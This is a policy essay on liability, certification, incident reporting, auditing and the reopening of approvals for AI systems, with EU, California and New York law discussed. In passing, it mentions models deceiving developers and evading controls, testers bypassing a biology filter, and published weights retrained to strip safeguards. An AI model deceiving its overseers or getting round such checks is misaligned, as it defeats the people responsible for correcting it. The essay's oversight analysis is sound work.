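If following the rules is a complete defence, the developer saves $2 million by skipping the second test, and victims lose another $3 million. The defence would not have reduced safety if the required test had been the only one worth running. Its effect on safety therefore depends on how good the rules are, and the rules for frontier AI are still poor. California lets developers choose their own risk thresholds, so a defence for following a safety framework would let a company set the conditions for its own immunity.

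Companies would also have more reason to influence the rules if compliance protected them from lawsuits. A certificate that brings immunity is valuable to a company even if it is wrong, as a triple-A rating was to a bank. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Liability shields can also keep evidence hidden. Injured people who sue can demand a company's internal documents, and documents from lawsuits revealed how Merck had played down Vioxx's dangers. Most proposed shields make an exception for companies that deceive the regulator, but if the shield ends a case before the company has to hand over its files, the deception may never come out.

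Evidence from small aircraft suggests that protecting companies from liability can reduce accidents. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that losing the right to sue was associated with about a 14% lower chance of an accident, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. But the makers could no longer change the design of aircraft sold 18 years earlier, so the protection couldn't make those designs worse. An AI developer, by contrast, keeps control of its model, and bystanders can't protect themselves by using it more carefully.

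A complete defence seems justified only if an independent regulator has examined the specific risk that caused the harm, the company disclosed everything it knew, and the injured person has another way to get compensation. A presumption of reasonable care might suit a well-tested AI system that reads scans. Developers of frontier models have a much weaker case for even that presumption, because nobody can yet specify which tests would be enough.

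### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks even ordinary negligence law protects AI developers too much. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat developing the most dangerous AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and hold developers strictly liable.

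He argues in part that injured people usually have to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so there may be none to name. In the example above, a victim who has never heard of the second test can't accuse the developer of skipping it. Strict liability avoids this problem by giving the developer a reason to look for useful precautions itself.

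Courts applying negligence law also rarely consider whether a company should have released a product at all. Suppose the model in the example is worth $4 million to its developer before the cost of testing, and nothing to anyone else. The two tests would cost $3 million and the remaining harm $2 million, so it would be better not to release the model. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only for the tests, so it releases the model and makes $1 million. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the harm and would lose $1 million, so it would not release the model.

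Neither rule works for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no court to hear the case. Weil proposes charging the developer for part of that risk when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 1% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same weakness and does $50 million of damage. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident. A 1% chance of paying $1 billion is an expected cost of $10 million, so the developer would face the catastrophe's full expected cost in advance.

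This calculation requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by enormous factors. A court that assumed a chance of one in 100,000 would have to award $10 billion instead. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the actual damages would rarely be constitutional. The award in this example is 20 times the actual damages. Legislation could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but probably not the constitutional limit. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident beforehand as a warning.

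Strict liability can also block useful models. If users of the $4 million model would gain another $20 million from it, releasing it would clearly be worthwhile, but a strictly liable developer would still refuse unless it could charge them for some of that gain. Supporters of strict liability can answer that governments could subsidise valuable models directly, which seems better than making accident victims pay for them. But governments would have to identify the valuable models, and they may be no better at that than at identifying the dangerous ones.

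Even under strict liability, victims have to prove that the model caused the harm. Strict liability therefore works better when an agent breaks into a company's network and leaves evidence in the logs than when a criminal combines a model's advice with other sources.

### Certifiers, insurers and compensation funds

When the law shields the maker from liability, or the maker has no money, victims may turn to whoever certified the product. Women with PIP implants did this with mixed results, and rating agencies resisted similar claims by arguing that their ratings were opinions. American courts have sometimes held private certifiers responsible for careless approval. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in her new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because advertisements for the shoes had carried the magazine's seal of approval. Government certifiers are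 much harder to sue. In a 1984 case that followed a fatal fire on a Boeing 707, the Supreme Court ruled that people couldn't sue the FAA over its decision to check aircraft designs only by sampling.

A private AI auditor that earns a $2 million fee can't pay for a $100 million accident, and few firms would take the work if the law made them liable for the whole amount. Lawmakers could instead make auditors liable for careless work up to several times their fee and require them to carry insurance. That would punish careless auditors but leave most of the victims' losses unpaid.

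Insurers could pay more, and they have a reason to check safety themselves. If a careful developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion accident, its annual premium has to cover an expected loss of $50 million. For a careless developer with a 1-in-100 chance, the premium would have to cover $500 million. That difference would give developers a strong incentive to take care if insurers could tell the two apart, but insurers have little history to judge them by. A flaw in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies.

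The nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem since 1957. American law requires each nuclear plant to buy as much private insurance as the market will reasonably offer. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the reactor operators have to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any further losses. Frontier AI developers could share their losses in the same way, which would give each a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's liability, so the public would bear most of the cost of the worst accident.

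A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Congress created one in 1986 to end the vaccine crisis. Makers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, and people who think a vaccine injured them must apply to the fund before they can sue the maker. If the injury is listed for that vaccine and began within a set time, the fund presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, they have to prove it did. The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings, but no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. It has paid out more than $5 billion. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court decided that the 1986 law also bars lawsuits claiming that a maker should have designed a vaccine more safely.

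This is fairer than only shielding companies from liability, because the injured get something in return for giving up part of their right to sue. But how fair it is depends heavily on the terms. A separate, less generous programme covers emergency products such as Covid vaccines, and by 2025 it had paid fewer than 1% of the people who filed Covid claims.

An AI fund would work best for common injuries with a recognisable cause, such as a delayed cancer diagnosis after a medical program misses a tumour visible on the scan. Listing the injuries to cover would be much harder for a general-purpose model, whose harms range from bad legal advice to cyberattacks. A flat tax on AI use would charge careful and careless developers the same rate. The fund could avoid this by raising a developer's contribution each time it paid a claim involving that developer's model, as car insurers raise premiums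 after an accident.

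## How should a properly made decision be reopened?

Compensation helps people injured by a mistaken approval, but it leaves the system in use, so somebody must also be able to change the decision. This is difficult when everyone followed the rules, because the power to undo an approval often depends on finding that somebody broke a rule.

### Acting against a system that complies

Article 82 of the EU AI Act can apply even when no rule has been broken. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Separate provisions cover general-purpose models.

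The procedure starts with the evaluation in the European Commission's *Article 79*. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, must first have "sufficient reason" to think a system presents a risk. EU product law counts only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. The authority then checks the system against all the AI Act's requirements. If the system fails, the company responsible must fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

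If the system complies but the authority still finds a risk, the European Commission's *Article 82* gives the next steps:

1. After consulting the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, the authority orders the company to remove the risk, and may set a deadline.
2. The company corrects every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU.
3. The member state immediately tells the Commission and the other member states which system it is, where it came from, what the risk is, and what the authority has ordered and for how long.
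4. The Commission consults the states and companies involved, decides whether the order was justified, and proposes other measures if necessary.

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) also gives the company rights. The authority must state the exact grounds for its order and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

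Article 82 corrects only the individual system. If a system met every requirement and was still dangerous, the requirements probably missed something, and a rival's product may have the same fault. Yet Article 82 doesn't oblige anyone to change the requirements. It also gives the public no clear way to start its process. The Act lets anyone complain about a suspected infringement, but a person hurt by a compliant system isn't alleging one. An authority could still treat the complaint as a reason to investigate.

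### Why authorities can't use it yet

The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and the July amendment didn't change that date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes. Article 82 therefore already applies. But the rules defining high-risk systems and the requirements for them don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. Until then, an authority can hardly find that a high-risk system meets those requirements, so Article 82 will probably go unused for at least another year.

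Some systems may remain exempt from the high-risk rules for much longer. The amendment, published as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), exempts systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same model without new certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

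Exempting existing products from new rules until they undergo a major redesign is fair to companies that built them under the old rules, but it gives those companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a product safer. If an exempt system were dangerous, authorities would have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical devices, to deal with it.

### Approvals that expire

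If an approval expires, the company has to show that it deserves another. Otherwise, the regulator has to build a case for withdrawing the approval, which took the FDA almost four years with Makena, an injection that turned out not to prevent early births.

Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for the AI Act's listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. The company can renew it after a new assessment. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the company fixes the problem by the body's deadline. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the company must be able to appeal.

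The body must also report refusals, suspensions and withdrawals to the authority that supervises it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*. The Act also requires it to tell other notified bodies, which should make it harder for a refused company to shop around quietly for a more lenient assessor, the way sellers of mortgage securities could.

But expiry corrects mistakes slowly. If a fault appears at a random point in a four-year certificate, the renewal is on average two years away. A company that updates its system every month would release 48 versions over those four years. The Act therefore also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the company planned and documented in the original assessment. Expiry dates also create work when nothing has gone wrong, and the resulting backlog is partly why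 the Commission now wants to drop the five-year limit on medical device certificates.

### Findings that lapse when something changes

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit certificate list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, along with the changes that would require another review. If one of those changes happened, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it.

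This would catch a problem called configuration drift. A company can leave a model unchanged but loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model. An audit of the original setup would still describe it accurately, but customers would no longer be using that setup.

Deciding which changes matter is hard, and there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a review. Suppose a developer makes 50 updates a year, two of which make its model materially less safe. The low end of Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for their most basic audit is $300,000, so auditing every update would cost at least $15 million a year. If automatic tests flagged 90% of the bad updates and 10% of the harmless ones, auditors would review six or seven updates a year for about $2 million. The tests would miss about one bad update every five years. Whether that is good enough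 depends on how much harm the missed update could do before somebody noticed.

The proposed levels of assurance also help to show when a finding needs another look:

| Level | What the auditor gets | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months, mostly testing the model from outside | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between the company's documents and what it does |
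| 2 | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and deeper access to the model | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to models and records | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous checks, including hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

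If a level 1 auditor relied on a company statement that turns out to be false, the finding should lapse even though the auditor did nothing wrong. A level 2 auditor reproduces some of the company's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers use, so fewer later discoveries should overturn the finding.

### Reporting incidents

A regulator can't reconsider an approval if nobody tells it what went wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If a fault were harming ten people a day, California's 12 extra days could mean 120 more people harmed before the state heard about it. But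 a report written within 72 hours will contain more guesses, so it makes sense to ask for a short notice first and a fuller account later.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's attempt to deceive its developer and get around its controls can count without injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many near misses therefore don't have to be reported, even though they could reveal a bad approval before anyone gets hurt.

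New York's form will include the date, a short description of the incident, why it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The public will also be able to file reports. Adding how often people had used the model in the same way without trouble would help the regulator estimate a failure rate. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote describes how to sort such reports as one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

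### Investigating without blame

People who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet, so aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who is to blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of a crash investigation is to prevent future accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates but can't fine anyone or change a regulation. It publishes the probable cause and makes recommendations, and the Transportation Department has 90 days to reply to those it receives. Nobody can use the Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect.

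Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Transportation Department in a 1974 law, because honest investigators may have to criticise the department. The same reasoning applies to AI, since an agency that approved a system has a conflict of interest when it investigates that system's failure, and so does the company that built it.

Prosecutors and regulators can still pursue people who lied or broke the rules, but they have to run their own inquiries.

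A California policy report suggested a public registry of AI incidents like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. A registry would help people spot patterns, but somebody would still have to investigate the serious cases. The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to do this for cyberattacks. The board couldn't compel anyone to testify, and in January 2025 the government dismissed its members in the middle of an investigation. A similar board for AI would need the power to demand evidence and members whom officials can't easily remove.

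It would also have to act fast to preserve that evidence. Aircraft wreckage stays where investigators can examine it, whereas a developer may replace a faulty model within hours, for good reasons, and later delete the logs. The European Commission's AI Office can order a company to keep the relevant data and documents for systems the office supervises.

### Checking the auditors

When one approval proves wrong, others by the same assessor may be wrong too. Under the AI Act, when a notified body loses its official status, the authority in charge must assess the effect on the certificates the body has issued and report within three months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The authority must also require the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

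Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to oversee those who audit frontier developers. It is modelled on the board Congress created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would be a non-profit, and its standards would need government approval. It could pay more than the civil service, which would help it hire people who might otherwise work for AI companies. It would inspect audits, fine careless auditors and take away their accreditation.

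The oversight body could give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. This is a good way to catch carelessness, but it wouldn't catch a mistake in rules that both auditors follow. The body would therefore also need to compare audit findings with what happened later, and change its standards when careful auditors keep missing the same thing.

A body that oversees AI auditors could become too close to the industry, or to one government. Brundage and colleagues suggest reserving many of its board seats for people from outside AI and auditing, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. Because the necessary laws may take years to pass, they also want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for independent studies of audit quality in the meantime. These studies are a weaker safeguard because nobody has to act on the results.

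### What a refused developer should be able to demand

A developer whose model is refused first needs reasons specific enough to act on, such as "testers bypassed the biology filter in 14 of 200 attempts, and the limit is two" rather than "the model is unsafe." Before the AI Office finds a company non-compliant, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. The company can also see much of the file, but not the authorities' internal documents or their correspondence with each other.

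Complete disclosure could spoil the tests. A developer that received all 200 prompts could train its model to refuse those and little else. An independent expert could instead check the prompts and results on the developer's behalf.

The developer should also be able to correct factual mistakes before the decision becomes final. Brundage and colleagues would give audited companies this right and record their objections alongside the auditor's answers. The record would make it easier to see whether the company corrected an error or talked the auditor out of a conclusion.

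Regulators should have a deadline, but missing it shouldn't mean automatic approval, as it did for new drugs under America's 1938 law. It would be safer to send an overdue case to the appeal body, which could demand an explanation and set a final date.

A developer should need new evidence to reopen a refusal, rather than being able to just ask again. If an assessor has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing a particular dangerous system, a developer that gets five independent attempts has a 41% chance of getting it passed at least once. The developer should therefore have to show what has changed in the system or the evidence, and the assessor should consider the old results alongside the new ones.

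On appeal, courts usually ask whether a regulator acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether its answer was right, so a court could uphold a mistaken refusal because the regulator had followed its procedure. EU judges can cancel an AI Office fine or change its amount, but that power doesn't give them the technical expertise to judge whether a filter works. A developer needs access to a technical panel that has no members from the original team and can review the evidence and replace the decision.

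When a refusal to release a system is disputed, the best answer is sometimes a limited release that could settle the argument. By August 2027, every EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out a system under an agreed plan and official supervision. The EU AI Act also allows tests in real conditions before a product goes on sale, normally for up to six months. Such a trial could show whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, but it wouldn't suit a risk such as a system helping people make weapons.

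### The case for leaving decisions alone

If regulators can change any decision at any time, nobody can safely rely on one. A hospital that buys an approved system trains its staff, rearranges its work and may get rid of its old equipment. Switching off the new system overnight could harm patients, even if done for a good reason. Companies would also invest less in products that might lose their approval without new evidence.

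An official who can reopen a decision at will has power over the company it affects. The official could hint at another review after a chief executive criticises the government, or drop one after a donation. Rivals could ask for reviews just to cause delay. Pressure can also come from the public. A single shocking accident may lead people to demand a ban on a system that is safer than what it replaced.

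Repeated reviews can produce mistakes too. If each review has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe system, ten independent reviews have a 40% chance of failing it at least once. Opponents who can keep asking for reviews will probably get the answer they want eventually.

The AI Act's new rules on commitments limit when a closed case can be reopened. If a company under investigation promises to fix a problem, the AI Office can make the promise binding and close the case. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the office may reopen it if the facts have materially changed, if the company breaks its promise, or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

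These grounds are sensible, but they don't clearly cover an honest mistake. Suppose a company reports everything it knows, the office accepts its promises, and a year later researchers discover a danger that was there all along. The facts haven't changed and the company has kept its word. The office could argue that the original information was "incomplete", but that seems a little unfair to a company that had no way of knowing. It would be clearer to add a fourth ground for significant new evidence that nobody could reasonably have had at the time.

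The need for decisions to be final is a good reason to require evidence before changing one, but a weak reason to refuse to consider that evidence. A regulator can protect people who relied on an approval by giving them notice, time to adapt or permission to continue with extra precautions. It can make political pressure harder to apply by publishing who asked for the review, what evidence they gave, and why it agreed to the request.

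### When there is nothing to recall

All these tools work only if somebody can still change or withdraw the system, as the maker of an AI device often can with a software update.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the copies. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them. If 10,000 people download a model and 99% delete it when asked, 100 people still have it, and those most likely to keep it include people who want to use it for harm. Anyone who keeps a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards and can ignore any updates.

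EU law partly allows for this. The July amendment bans AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, including systems that lack adequate safeguards against it. If users get around the safeguards, the company must take corrective measures, but only ones that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it was open-source. That is realistic, since a company can't retrieve files from strangers' computers. But it also means that a company may have to do less about a mistake if it released the system in a way that made mistakes impossible to correct.

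After a model's weights are published, a regulator can still ask hosting sites to remove them, warn businesses that built products on them, and help likely targets protect themselves, but it can't undo the release. A decision to publish weights therefore needs more evidence than a decision to offer the same model through a website. Offering the model through a website for several months first would reveal some of the problems while the developer could still switch it off.

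### A hypothetical case in an emergency department

*This case and its figures are invented.* In 2029, a company seeks approval for an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The standard allows it to miss no more than 2% of patients who need immediate care. In a test on the records of 3,000 such patients, it misses 45, or 1.5%. Even allowing for chance, its true miss rate is probably below 2%. The notified body checks everything the rules require and issues a certificate.

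Nine months later, the system ranks an 84-year-old woman with a severe infection but no fever as low priority, and she dies after waiting three hours. Her death alone doesn't show that the approval was wrong, but the hospital reports it, and two other hospitals report similar cases.

The market surveillance authority picks five hospitals at random and examines the records of all 400 of their urgent patients over 80. The system missed 32 of them, or 8%. Only 100 of the 3,000 patients in the original test were that old, so the problem barely affected the average miss rate. In real emergency departments, a quarter of urgent patients are over 80 and the system's overall miss rate is about 3%, so the approval was mistaken.

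The authority now has to decide what to do while it investigates further. Nurses working without the system miss 3% of urgent patients of any age. For every 2,000 urgent patients, the choices look like this:

| Interim measure | Missed, over 80 | Missed, younger | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the system for everyone | 40 | 21 | 61 |
| Stop using it | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Use it only for patients of 80 or under | 15 | 21 | 36 |

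A complete ban would be no better than doing nothing, because it would take a good tool away from younger patients. The authority therefore immediately orders hospitals, through the company, to have nurses assess everyone over 80. It gives the company a hearing the following week and schedules a review of the order for two months later. The company argues that some nurses entered temperatures late. The authority checks, finds that late entries explain three of the 32 misses, and keeps the limit.

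A team that had no part in the approval then re-examines the system. It finds that the company trained the system on too few older patients, who often have serious infections without a fever. The company retrains the system and tests it on 1,000 urgent patients over 80, and the new version misses 12. The team checks that this version isn't worse for younger people than the old one. The authority lifts the limit, which settles what to do about the system.

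The rule needs a separate correction, because another company could pass the same test with the same fault. The new standard requires results for each large age group and applies the 2% limit to each. Companies with existing certificates get six months to supply the figures. They can keep selling in the meantime unless there is evidence of a similar problem, so hospitals don't lose every system at once because one had a fault.

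How to treat the people involved depends on what they knew. Punishing the notified body's assessors would be unfair. They could have noticed that the system had missed four of the 100 oldest patients in the original test, but the rules didn't ask for a breakdown by age, and a system equally good at all ages would still miss at least four of them about one time in 20. The assessors should still check their other certificates for the same gap. An investigator who can't discipline anyone interviews the nurses, and one nurse admits that she had noticed the odd rankings months earlier but assumed the computer was right. Better training might have prompted her to speak up.

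If the company's own staff had found the 8% figure in the third month and left it out of their reports, the company would deserve a penalty for hiding the problem, even if by luck no patient had died.
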